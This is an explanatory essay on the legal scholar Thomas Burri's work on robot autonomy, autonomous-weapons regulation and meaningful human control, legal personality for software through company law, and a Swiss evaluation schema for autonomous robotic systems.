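# Thomas Burri on international law, autonomous systems and machine personhood

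## Burri's career and the meaning of robot autonomy, 2011 to 2016

Thomas Burri is professor of international law and European law at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. He writes about international courts, especially the International Court of Justice, and about the law and ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. According to RegHorizon's short biography, *Thomas Burri*, he began researching technology in 2012. His main early article on the subject is about what people mean by "autonomy" when they use the word for a machine.

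Burri came to St. Gallen as an assistant professor in 2011. He became an associate professor in February 2021 (University of St.Gallen, *Appointment*, 2021) and was appointed full professor from 1 August 2026 (University of St.Gallen, *Appointment*, 2026). Before he worked on robots, he had studied autonomy in the older, political sense. His 2009 doctoral thesis, "Models of Autonomy?", was about minority regimes in Hungary and French Polynesia. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) traces the word to Greek thought about the self-determination of cities. Engineers later used it in a much narrower sense. On a conveyor belt or a robot assembly line, both the goal and the means are fixed in advance, and "autonomous" at first meant only that a machine had some latitude over the means.

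In 2016 Burri also had a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in Barcelona. It was probably *Machine Learning and the Law* (2017), subtitled "5 Theses", which he later posted online. A symposium at the conference had the same title. For that symposium, Weller, Grant and colleagues proposed in *Machine Learning and the Law* to discuss privacy, liability, transparency and fairness in algorithms that approve bank loans, drive cars or predict whether a prisoner will reoffend.

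### Two views of one word

In *The Politics of Robot Autonomy* (2017), an article for a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* on "the Man and the Machine", Burri separates two understandings of autonomy. The technical understanding, which he calls the operators' view, concerns what engineers can achieve now with code. People who hold the philosophical understanding, which he calls the observers' view, try to anticipate how robots will evolve. Burri writes that the two views sometimes clash, but that neither is "necessarily truer than the other", because real-life factors drive each of them and each has its own justification.

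Burri uses the labels to sort ideas rather than people, although they suggest two camps, roboticists and campaigners. He contrasts his approach with that of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, who had asked what engineers, lawyers and the public each picture when they talk about controlling a robot. For Burri, a person can hold a view that their job would not suggest. John MacBride, a former lieutenant colonel who co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is perhaps an example, because he leans towards the observers' view although one would expect a soldier to share the operators'. The journalist John Markoff leans towards the operators' view, but Burri thinks cases like his are rarer.

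Other writers had noticed the split earlier. *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2007) contrasts a technical meaning of autonomy in robotics, performing tasks independently, with what philosophers mean by it. Burri cites a 2010 complaint by Philip Alston, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, that "autonomous" could refer to moral reasoning or merely to acting without human control, as a thermometer does.

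In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosophical notion of autonomy is the basis of responsibility and personhood, whereas the weaker, technical notion is a matter of degree, and a system can have a good deal of it without raising any question of responsibility. Personhood in this philosophical sense differs from legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, such as to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company has legal personality though nobody thinks it has a mind. The American law professor Shawn Bayern based a proposal for giving software a legal form on this fact.

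Burri mainly adds to the older distinction by refusing to rank its two sides. He takes his method from the legal theorist Jack Balkin, whose 1987 article on deconstruction showed lawyers how to look for pairs of opposed ideas in which one is treated as basic, and to ask whether the ranking could be reversed. Burri therefore doesn't treat the engineers' meaning of autonomy as the real one and every other meaning as science fiction. Ugo Pagallo, who wrote *The Law of Robots*, had concluded from the same "recurring stalemates on definitional issues" that lawyers should be pragmatic and concentrate on the law, whereas Burri saw the stalemates as a reason to deconstruct the definitions.

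### The robots in California

Burri observed the two views at two events. One was the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response contest, which the Pentagon's research agency held in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015. Twenty-three teams took part. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) describes the robots as "semi-autonomous". Operators worked from control rooms over degraded communications, and each team had to devise its own way of controlling its robot. Burri went round the teams and the exhibitors' stands asking questions, and logged the conversations in his notes by booth and time of day.

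The team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used supervised autonomy, in which a person gives the robot a task and the software works out the movements. Burri quotes the team's account of how its humanoid robot, Atlas, walked. The robot first scanned the terrain with a laser to find obstacles. The software then computed regions where a foot could safely come down. It found a feasible sequence of footsteps by solving an optimisation problem that combined yes-or-no choices (which region for which step) with continuous ones (exactly where to put the foot). Finally, it calculated how the pressure under the feet should shift along the way and passed the result to the controller that moved the joints.

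Neil Richards and William Smart wrote of remotely operated robots in general that operators have good control over what the robot does but "only loose control over how it does it". Carnegie Mellon University's robot CHIMP worked similarly. Its operators gave general instructions, and the robot planned its own limb movements and grasps from a three-dimensional model of its surroundings. The team's leader, Tony Stentz, said they had added autonomy since the earlier trials to make the robot faster and less dependent on a good connection.

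Autonomy in this sense is an engineering choice with advantages and drawbacks, and some teams chose to use little of it. A member of the University of Bonn's team told Burri that their robot, Momaro, had "very little autonomy" because the competition hardly rewarded it. The team had barely practised the driving task and was taping the robot together minutes before the start, but Momaro completed seven of the eight tasks on the first day in 34 minutes. Bonn finished fourth, behind three teams that completed all eight. One good run by one robot is weak evidence about the value of autonomy in general, but it shows that a robot can be capable without being very autonomous.

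The contest also gave the operators reasons to be modest. A robot called Running Man needed several minutes to take a few steps over rubble, and DARPA released a compilation of robots falling over. Gill Pratt, who ran the challenge, called the machines "lab prototypes" and said they were many years from deployment. At the stand of the manufacturer iRobot, Burri heard that the armed forces apparently want no autonomy near a bomb that needs disarming. The operators' view therefore seems to depend on what the hardware can do, what the contest rules reward and what the customer will accept. Burri's conversations were informal, usually with one person per stand, so they illustrate this view but are weak evidence of how common it is.

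Burri also saw the observers' view in the crowd at Pomona. People's faces and reactions when a robot fell showed that they were treating the machines as something like human beings. Manufacturers sometimes encourage this. In 2014 the German company Kuka published a video in which one of its robots narrowly lost a table-tennis match to the champion Timo Boll, and it emerged only later that the match had never happened. Burri comments that companies add to the uncertainty when they advertise with the observers' picture of a robot. Another part of the explanation, according to Richards and Smart, is that few people have seen an actual robot, so they reason from depictions.

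### The talks in Geneva

Burri also worked in the context of a diplomatic debate about weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. In April 2013 a report by Christof Heyns, Alston's successor at the United Nations, recommended that states declare national moratoria on at least the testing, production, transfer and use of "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on an international framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pressed for a ban.

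States took the matter up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The convention is part of international humanitarian law, the rules on how armed conflict may be conducted. One of those rules is the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians. The intergovernmental discussion began in 2014 (SIPRI, 2020), with informal meetings of experts each year. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, covers the third meeting, held from 11 to 15 April 2016. Participants proposed turning the informal series into a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which the treaty's review conference would decide on in December.

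Most of this debate concerned things that did not exist. Burri collects Human Rights Watch's statements on the point. In 2014 the organisation wrote that fully autonomous weapons "have yet to be created", though technology was moving rapidly in that direction. In April 2015 it wrote that precursors were "already in use or development", and by November that the weapons were "years, not decades, away". The campaigners wanted a preventive ban, on the model of the earlier ban on blinding lasers, so they had to describe the weapons before they existed. This is probably the best justification for the observers' view, although a reader with Pomona in mind might dismiss the statements as poor engineering. The justification does not depend on the forecast being right about the date.

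The view also has weaknesses. Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson argue in *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* that people use "autonomy" as a metaphor and so treat the robot's autonomy as a black box, without looking at how engineers and others produce it. Burri makes a related point about landmines, which most states banned by treaty in 1997. The literature on that campaign pictured mines as machines that lie in wait, beyond the control of soldier or state. He remarks that people who hold the observers' view would describe autonomous robots in the same words. He also cites that literature's warning that the landmine campaign held no single lesson for other issues, which he says should interest Human Rights Watch.

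By 2016 many participants hoped to avoid the dispute over autonomy by turning to "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep real, not merely formal, control over critical decisions such as the use of force. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof called the notion "immensely popular" but saw no consensus on what it required. Burri was less sure that it was popular but agreed that there was no consensus. He added that much the same could be said of Crootof's own definition of an autonomous weapon, which depends on the machine "independently" selecting and engaging targets. Another scholar, Thompson Chengeta, proposed defining control separately for states, manufacturers, programmers and fighters. Burri thought these questions were necessary, but he also thought they showed how similar the notions of human control and autonomy are.

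The argument is strong, and definitions from the period support it. Human Rights Watch (2016) opposed weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under that wording, nobody can say which weapons are fully autonomous without knowing how much control is meaningful. The technical definition in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also ties autonomy to control, since it treats a system as autonomous to a certain degree *with respect to* human control. Autonomy and control then describe the same scale. The Pentagon's 2012 directive has the same problem, because it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* observes, leaves "appropriate" open. The meaning of control was still among the most contentious topics of the talks in 2022, according to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's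 disarmament research institute.

Changing the phrase from "autonomy" to "control" still has some merit. A rule about control states what a commander must keep control of, while a rule about autonomy describes a machine, so the commander's duty has to be inferred. Both rules need a threshold, but a lawyer may find it easier to argue about what a person should have done.

### A definition for lawmakers

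Burri's distinction helps explain why competent people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist, which matters to a legislator deciding what a ban should cover. Crootof's 2015 article is titled "The Killer Robots Are Here", but Human Rights Watch wrote in the same year that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", and the Arms Control Association's article of October 2016 likewise reports only precursors and demonstrators. Much of this disagreement comes from the definition. If "autonomous" means selecting and attacking a target without an operator's intervention, a ban would probably cover equipment already in service. If it means something closer to a soldier's judgement, the ban would be purely preventive. A drafter can tell which definition a proposed text uses by checking it against existing systems.

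Beyond that, the distinction gives little guidance, since being told that neither view is truer doesn't help anyone choose a definition. Here Pagallo's pragmatism looks better than Burri allowed. Participants in the weapons debate were already being pragmatic. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2016), held that March, looked at the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and so could draw on experience with weapons that armies already had. In April, Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, proposed a legal test to the CCW meeting. Her *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) treats the situational awareness that the principle requires as a condition of lawful autonomy, whether humans, machines or a combination of them are acting. The test depends on what the law demands in an attack, and it works the same way under either of Burri's views.

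Simon Chesterman's chapter *Autonomy* (2021) approaches the question from a regulator's perspective. Chesterman finds that the word's meaning gets surprisingly little attention, and asks why a given use of autonomy is troubling: because the risk is hard to manage, because a machine should not perform the function at all, or because a public authority is handing over its powers. These concerns lead to different rules, such as safety standards for driverless cars and a prohibition for some weapons, whereas asking whether autonomy is present or future does not. A University of Queensland teaching page makes the same point as Burri, that people with diverging views of autonomy talk past each other in regulatory debates. It also describes autonomy as relational, task-specific and a continuum. If that is right, a single statutory definition for all machines is probably a mistake.

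### From robots to software

In his article on robots, Burri distinguished them from software, citing the roboticist George Bekey, for whom robots differ from software agents in being "embodied and situated in the real world". Code behaves unexpectedly once it has a body. In one experiment, a swarm of a thousand small robots did things that idealised mathematical models had not predicted. Burri also thought that artificial intelligence advanced sector by sector. Success at the board game Go did not transfer easily to other games, and a self-driving car was far from being able to cook a meal.

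These were sound reasons for caution in 2016, but they apply poorly to the software agents of 2026, which pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves. Such agents have no bodies that can fall over, and a general-purpose model can switch between different kinds of task. Much of the gap between what code could do and what observers imagined has closed, at least for work on a computer. The part of Burri's distinction that contrasts the present with the future is therefore out of date.

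"Autonomy" still means one thing in robotics and another in ordinary speech. *AI Narrative Breakdown* describes this confusion in talk about current systems. It gives the proper technical term as "contextual autonomous capability", which makes the limitation explicit, while ordinary listeners hear a capacity for informed and uncoerced decisions. An agent that works out its own steps towards a user's goal is autonomous in the way MIT's Atlas was, with a person choosing the task and software determining how to do it. That alone does not make it a candidate for responsibility or rights.

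Two views of autonomy seem too few to account for machine learning, however. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, a systematic review, identifies six forms, one of which, "non-deterministic autonomy", concerns human involvement before the system runs. Curtis Karnow, whom Burri cites, had already limited autonomy to robots that learn on their own and reach a human's goal by methods the human cannot predict. Such unpredictability is a property of present code, so it fits the operators' view. But Burri calls predictability a crucial element of legal responsibility, and a program that its operator cannot predict already raises the accountability questions that Human Rights Watch was asking in 2015 about future weapons.

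## Legal personality for machines through company law, 2016 to 2018

A lawyer can give a machine many of the powers of a legal person without first settling what autonomy is. Burri worked on this possibility with Shawn Bayern and four other lawyers working in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) examined whether existing types of company could serve as legal "housing" for software. They addressed readers who might be "encouraged by, or alarmed at" the idea. They described what the law seems to allow without recommending that anyone do it, and wrote, "We do not aim here to be normative." Burri repeated the disclaimer in a blog post, *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*.

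### A company without members

Bayern's mechanism uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argued that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that others can discern. An operating agreement can therefore adopt a system's outputs as the company's own acts. The joint paper calls this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle". Businesses already apply it on a small scale. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, gives the example of owners whose agreement binds them to the result of a pay formula that software executes and no human follows in detail.

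One of the joint paper's examples is a cloud-storage service that manages itself. Customers pay through an automated interface, perhaps in cryptocurrency. The software spends the money on storage from providers such as Amazon or Oracle and retrieves customers' files on request. To give this service a legal form, a founder would take five steps:

1. The founder creates an LLC with one member, the founder, and files the paperwork with the state.
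2. The founder and the LLC enter into an operating agreement that governs the company's conduct.
3. The agreement specifies that the company will act as the storage software determines, on whatever conditions the founder sets.
4. The founder transfers the service's equipment to the company.
5. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company without any members.

When the software later orders more storage, the company makes a contract with the provider. The company can own its servers, sue a customer who does not pay, and be sued if it loses someone's files. The software need not be intelligent and only has to be autonomous in the engineers' modest sense, because the agreement adopts its outputs however it arrives at them.

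The fifth step is the contested one. More than twenty US states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that an operating agreement may change or remove this default rule. New York's statute allows 180 days or "such other period as is provided for" in the agreement. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, whatever the statutes' wording, because a company without members would violate their intent.

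Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answered with a workaround. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, but no human remains in either. This is more persuasive than the argument from the 90-day rule, because a court would not have to accept a company with no members. The joint paper also cites a historical precedent for judicial tolerance. In *Salomon v. Salomon* (1897), the English courts recognised a one-person company, although many had believed the statute was never meant to allow one.

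### Germany, Switzerland and Britain

Bayern and colleagues found no European company form as flexible as the LLC. Its German equivalent is the GmbH, and German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH can exist without members. This could happen if a GmbH acquired all its own shares or inherited them from its sole owner. Some scholars consider any act with this result void, and others think the company could continue permanently. The prevailing opinion is that it may exist for a transitional period before it dissolves.

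A central argument against a permanent memberless GmbH is that it would have no functioning body to make decisions. The joint paper's reply is that an autonomous system could make them. That reply is clever but incomplete, because German law accepts only natural persons as directors, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule. Bayern and colleagues conclude that a GmbH could house an autonomous system only with a human member as a chaperone. They also write that the sole member of a GmbH must be a human being. This seems to be a mistake, since German companies commonly own GmbH subsidiaries outright, so the requirement of a human director is the firmer obstacle.

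Swiss stock corporations and LLCs cannot own all of their own shares, and each needs at least one human director or manager. A Swiss foundation looks more suitable because it is an estate dedicated to a purpose and never has members. But the government requires at least three trustees, all of them human, and a public authority permanently supervises the foundation. The purpose must also benefit somebody. A foundation that ran software purely for the software's own sake might fail this test, whereas the cloud-storage service would pass because it benefits its users. Trustees who leave decisions to the software risk liability for those decisions.

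In the United Kingdom an ordinary company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) needs no board. In the cautious version of the scheme, the LLP's partners are two companies, which agree to adopt the software's acts as the partnership's own and keep only formal duties such as authenticating the accounts. In the bolder version, both partners withdraw at the same time. The statute makes a partner personally liable for letting an LLP operate for more than six months with fewer than two members, but no partner would remain to be liable, and no explicit rule requires the LLP to stop operating. The LLP would probably not last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody could authenticate the accounts.

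### The joint paper's four concerns

Bayern and colleagues sketch three answers to whether the storage company could invoke a constitutional right to property if a state expropriated it. A formalist court would say yes, because the company is a legal person. A court that thinks companies have rights only because people act through them would say no, since no people act through this one. A pragmatic court might grant the right to property but refuse a right to free speech in elections. Bayern and colleagues leave the choice open and suggest that it may depend on how early the courts address the matter.

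The concern about informal influence arises even where the law keeps humans in charge. Managers who find a system useful may consult it, then cite it to justify their decisions, and finally defer to it out of habit. The concern remains relevant in 2026, when a company can leave much of its work to software agents without changing its legal form.

Another concern is that the scheme indefinitely uses rules designed for the end of a company's life. Rules about companies without members exist so that someone can wind up the business in an orderly way, pay its creditors or pass it to heirs. A company that operates under them permanently is also hard to change, because the founder who could have rewritten its agreement has gone. It would have to hire a programmer to adapt the software, and the programmer might then be the only person with real influence over the company. The fourth concern is that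 company law gives programmers no formal role and contains few or no rules about them.

### Free movement of algorithms

In *Free Movement of Algorithms*, a chapter he wrote alone for a handbook on the law of artificial intelligence, Burri (2017) then asked what would happen when such a company crossed a border inside the European Union. He argues that once one member state's law has given an artificially intelligent company legal personality, the company can rely on freedom of establishment, the treaty right of persons and companies of one member state to set up and do business in another. In his blog summary of the chapter, Burri bases this conclusion on three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

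In *Daily Mail* (1988), a British holding company wanted to move its central management to the Netherlands for tax reasons and remain a British company. The court held that the treaty gave it no right to do so, because companies exist only through the national law that creates them. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement by forming a company in Britain, where it never traded. Denmark refused to register a branch of the company, and the court held that this breached freedom of establishment. In *Überseering* (2002), German courts had not let a Dutch company sue over defective building work because, in their view, its real seat had moved to Germany. The court held that Germany had to respect the legal capacity the company had under Dutch law.

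Together, the judgments mean that the state of incorporation decides whether a company exists and the other member states must accept its decision. Burri therefore argues that all EU member states must recognize an artificially intelligent company, even those whose own law would not have allowed its creation.

Member states may restrict the movement of such companies only in narrow circumstances, and Burri calls human control a "key variable" in identifying them. If people control the company, a state can enforce its laws against them and has no good reason for special measures. If no human controls it in any way, the state might be unable to enforce its criminal law fully. It can then require the company to name a responsible natural person, on its letterhead or in a register, whom a court could hold criminally liable for the company's offences.

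Burri argues, however, that a state may not refuse to recognise the company, because a refusal would violate freedom of establishment, would not be suitable for ensuring enforcement, and would go further than enforcement requires. The point about suitability makes sense, since the software could keep running after a refusal, while creditors and prosecutors would have lost the legal person they could have proceeded against.

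A weakness of this reasoning is that it seems to require very little human control. A director who signs whatever the software proposes presumably exercises some kind of human control, so the company would escape the special measures, yet the joint paper warns about exactly this kind of complacent manager. Similarly, participants in the Geneva weapons talks could not agree on how much control is meaningful.

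In May 2016, a European Parliament report suggested a new legal status for robots called electronic personality. Burri thought it was probably unfeasible because the EU lacks the legislative power to introduce it and the necessary consensus might be hard to reach. The company route needs no EU legislation, so machines might still gain legal personality through the company law of a single permissive member state.

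One of the five arguments in Burri's *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is headed "As Artificially Intelligent Entities with Legal Personality Emerge, the Law Must Be Reviewed". In that heading, Burri treats the emergence of such entities as already under way and calls for a review of the law, though not for the creation of artificial persons. The joint paper made no call for action.

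### Does the chain hold?

Bayern and colleagues end the joint paper by calling it "unclear" how far countries will tolerate new uses of foreign company forms, while Burri calls recognition mandatory in his chapter. The difference comes partly from their examples. The joint paper considers an American LLC operating in Germany, and American companies cannot invoke the EU's freedom of establishment. German courts have more latitude outside EU law. In 2008, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a mere partnership.

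But Bayern and colleagues also raise a more general doubt in the joint paper, suggesting that mutual recognition assumes familiarity with a company form and what people use it for. *Centros* gives little support to such a condition, since the founders there used a British company for a purpose Denmark plainly disliked. Within the EU, Burri's reading is the better one. The main reservation is that the court has always let states act against fraud and abuse, and a judge might regard the permanent use of a winding-up rule as abuse.

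Later case law has mostly strengthened the premise. In *Polbud*, decided three months after Burri finished drafting the chapter, the court held that a Polish company could convert itself into a Luxembourg one by moving its registered office, without moving its business there. In *Edil Work 2* (2024), it held that Italy could not, as a general rule, apply its own law to the management of a Luxembourg company that did most of its business in Italy.

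The first step is the weakest, because it needs a member state that will create the company. The United States and Switzerland are outside the EU. The United Kingdom had the most promising European form, but British partnerships lost freedom of establishment at the end of 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. That leaves Germany, which requires a human director. None of the forms in the joint paper now gives a company without humans a right to recognition throughout the EU, and no such company seems to exist under the law of any other member state. The treaty also excludes non-profit bodies from freedom of establishment, which would be a problem for the joint paper's other example, a foundation in which software runs a perpetual digital archive.

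A GmbH with a human director and software doing most of the work can already move freely between EU member states. Burri's argument fully applies to such a company, but established EU company law already gives it this right.

### Who answers for the damage?

In the same year, Thomas Grant, one of the joint paper's six authors, joined the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyer Mihailis Diamantis in arguing that machines should not become legal persons. The joint paper is only about what the law permits, so Grant did not contradict himself. The three were responding to the European Parliament's idea of electronic persons, but their objection also applies to the memberless company.

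They worry most that people would use an artificial person to escape responsibility. They cite the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to try to corner the world tin market. When it became insolvent, the English courts would not make the states pay its debts. A court can occasionally "pierce the veil" of an ordinary company and hold the people behind it liable. But if the founder has left and no human directs the software, there may be nobody to hold liable. A court cannot imprison software, and a fund for compensating victims can run out.

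Bryson's 2026 blog post, *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, restates the case more broadly. Bryson writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, and that if the law made products responsible that a manufacturer can copy at speed, they would merely serve as "a vector of power for capital". The argument about peers has little force against Bayern's mechanism, because companies are not our peers either and Bayern is concerned only with a limited kind of personality, enough to perform basic legal functions.

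The argument about copying is more serious. A founder could set up thousands of memberless companies, each with little money and liable only for its own debts. Lynn LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) adds that legal entities would let algorithms conceal what they are while they trade and accumulate wealth. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot determine who controls the entities they charter, and an entity can move quickly to a more lenient jurisdiction.

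The best reply combines Bayern's work with Burri's. Bayern argues that the law cannot usefully distinguish an LLC whose last member has left from one with a single member. Everyone accepts single-member LLCs, and the member could promise by contract never to interfere with the software, so a ban on memberless companies would be easy to avoid. Bayern also notes that a memberless LLC is still subject to regulation and that the state could seek to dissolve it.

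This shows that a ban would achieve little. It does not show that the founder's departure is harmless, because a court may be able to reach even a passive member. Burri's responsible natural person would again give criminal courts someone to reach, but would not pay a victim's damages. The host state could not easily fill that gap by demanding its own minimum capital, because *Centros* and a later judgment, *Inspire Art* (2003), largely prevent it from doing so. The state that creates the company could require capital or insurance, and the objection is probably best understood as a case for making it do so.

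### The law in 2026

Burri has so far been right about electronic personality. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, reports that EU law treats even the most advanced AI systems as products, under rules that vary with risk. Pizzetti proposes adding an intermediate category, "legal agentivity", for systems that act independently in legal transactions, without equating them with human beings.

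Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that most legal systems could give AI personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Chesterman expects that if one state did so, others would probably recognise the result, which suggests that Burri's conclusion might hold in practice beyond the EU. Chesterman also accepts that states could create corporate structures for AI systems if needed, provided that any limit on liability is transparent. Chesterman and Bayern therefore disagree less than it first appears. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, trace much of the wider debate to a split between "singularist" and "clustered" theories of personhood. Bayern's thin personality is easier to accept under the clustered theory, which treats personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties.

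American states have moved further than European ones. An online forum post, *Legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*, lists laws in five American states. Vermont lets an LLC write blockchain-based governance into its charter. Wyoming and Tennessee let decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on rules coded into a blockchain, take the form of an LLC, while Utah and New Hampshire treat them as legal entities in their own right.

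Delaware is considering a company form for AI agents. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, describes an entity through which an agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued, inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) calls it potentially one of the first formal legal frameworks for commerce by AI agents. The plan was still a proposal in mid-November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, identified transparency as a big open question.

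Cawley (2026) writes in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* that the business, in Delaware, would need only one human. Bayern's scheme needs none once the founder has left, and it relies on statutes already in force. The human in the Delaware plan looks more like the responsible natural person whom Burri would allow a state to require, although freedom of establishment would not oblige an EU member state to recognise a Delaware company.

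## International law, autonomous weapons and human control, 2017 to 2026

In one week in the autumn of 2017, Burri released two works on AI and international law and lectured on the subject in Cambridge. One of the works, *International Law and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 27 October, makes five arguments, on automation, personhood, weapons systems, control and standardisation. Burri intends them to show where international law needs to adapt to AI and what existing law can offer for governing it. The *German Yearbook of International Law* (2018) published the article in a group on "the dehumanisation of activities", alongside pieces on automated merchant ships, aviation and cyber defence.

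### Automation, weapons and control

Burri claims that international law "will not be automated". Christen, Burri and colleagues (2017) give a reason that supports this claim in *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, published five days later. In the law chapter, on which Burri concentrated, they point out that attackers must respect both the principle of distinction and proportionality, which means that the military gain must be reasonable in relation to the damage. A lawful target can become unlawful within seconds, for example when a soldier signals surrender, and whoever decides may have little information or time. People have made these judgements so far, and if they continue to do so, the rules can remain addressed to commanders and soldiers.

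In the same chapter, however, Christen and colleagues note that a ban or new regulation could become partly redundant if engineers managed to program compliance with humanitarian law into the weapons. Burri's prediction therefore seems more likely to hold for the making of international law than for its application, because software may come to assess proportionality competently, but a treaty would still need the consent of states.

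Burri also predicted that the Geneva process would end in a ban, though only on systems "operating beyond meaningful human control". Christen and colleagues called the outcome uncertain and a strong ban unlikely, because too many weapons in lawful use already have some autonomy, such as the Aegis system that defends American warships. Even with blinding lasers, a clearer notion than "autonomy", experts needed two years to understand the subject, and states took four more to adopt a protocol to the convention. States' interests also diverged, since the likely owners of autonomous weapons would be reluctant to give up an advantage. Christen and colleagues thought a prohibition or regulation of specific uses more likely. This is compatible with Burri's limited ban, but only his own article predicts a ban.

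A ban with this limit depends on a definition of control. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) cites Burri's article for the concern that "meaningful human control" is "devoid of substance". His argument on control suggests a remedy, because he holds that existing international law offers "valuable insights" into what control over AI means and how far people may delegate to AI.

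Christen and colleagues' 2023 paper mentions one possible source for a standard of human control, the law on when a state is responsible for the acts of others. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied a test of "effective control" and held that the United States was not responsible for violations by the contras, the Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and armed, because nobody had shown that it directed the operations in question. In *Tadić* (1999), the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, overall control of an armed group. Applied to a weapon, the stricter test would require somebody to direct the particular attack, while the looser test would require only that somebody organise and plan the system's operations in general.

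Lawyers would thus have two worked-out thresholds for a phrase that had none. But both tests link a state to people whom a court could also punish, and a court cannot punish a weapon. A state is already responsible for what its soldiers do with their weapons, however autonomous the weapons are. It is harder to decide which individual is responsible for a war crime, and the contras' case does not settle that. Christen and colleagues add, in the 2017 chapter, that even armies without autonomous systems need many rules to put control in the right place.

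### A schema for buyers of robots

Governments buy robots without waiting for a definition. The technology centre of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, paid for the evaluation schema, and procurement staff are its main intended users. Christen and colleagues also wanted to inform Swiss arms-control officials and the Geneva debate. They drew on 21 interviews with experts and a two-day workshop in Zurich. The schema covers rescue and surveillance robots as well as weapons, but not cyber systems. An evaluator works through three steps:

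1. **Does the schema apply?** The system must be able to sense, compute, act physically and communicate. The evaluator then scores five dimensions of autonomy as low, medium or high: energy self-sufficiency, independence from human control, interaction with the environment, learning, and mobility. A single "high" brings the system in, five "lows" keep it out, and the evaluator decides other cases individually.
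2. **Did the designers intend it to harm?** The evaluator checks for a kinetic weapon, a device that damages the senses or nervous system, a design meant to terrify, and any other destructive device. If all four are absent, 29 general criteria apply. If any is present, eight more apply as well.
3. **How does it perform?** The evaluator rates each criterion green, amber or red, or grey if it does not fit the system, and can give it a high, medium or low weight.

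| Group | Criteria for all systems | Further criteria for systems intended to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | appearance; physical safeguards | degree of lethality |
| Behaviour | energy self-sufficiency; behaviour recorder; deception; dilemmas; safety testing; predictability; public information; respectful behaviour; attribution of responsibility; user interface; safeguards against users' errors | limits in time and space; human control of proportionality decisions; targeting |
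| Operator | overriding wrong decisions; control suited to the degree of autonomy; distribution of control; framing of ethical decisions; operator training; safeguards against operators' errors; access to training data | prevention of bias in targeting |
| Deployment | effects on the population; emergent properties; environmental effects; untrained people nearby | expansion of harmful missions; theatre of war |
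| Other | cybersecurity; dual use; misuse; personal data; severe accidents | public debate |

An imaginary drone circles over a land battlefield for an hour and dives onto vehicles that its software identifies as tanks. An operator sees each target on a screen and has a few seconds to call off the attack. The drone scores low on energy self-sufficiency, because it has only its battery, but high on mobility, so the schema applies. All 37 criteria also apply, because the drone carries an explosive charge.

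Some of the ratings are easy to predict. The framing of ethical decisions is red because the drone chooses the targets and the human can only reject them. The theatre of war is also red because civilians move about on land, where it is very hard for software to tell them from fighters. If there is a village nearby, somebody will have to assess proportionality, and a few seconds at a screen hardly guarantee human control of that assessment, so that rating is red too. Limits in time and space could be green if a reliable geofence and the battery confine the drone and the army intends to use them. Predictability would be amber if tests had produced rare surprises that engineers could explain afterwards.

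The schema's behaviour recorder criterion has a weakness. An evaluator may mark it grey if the conditions of use rule out a recorder, which is arguably true of a drone that blows itself up. Grey criteria do not count towards the overall assessment, so the drone would not be marked down even though investigators would lose evidence they need. A stricter evaluator would require the drone to transmit its data before impact.

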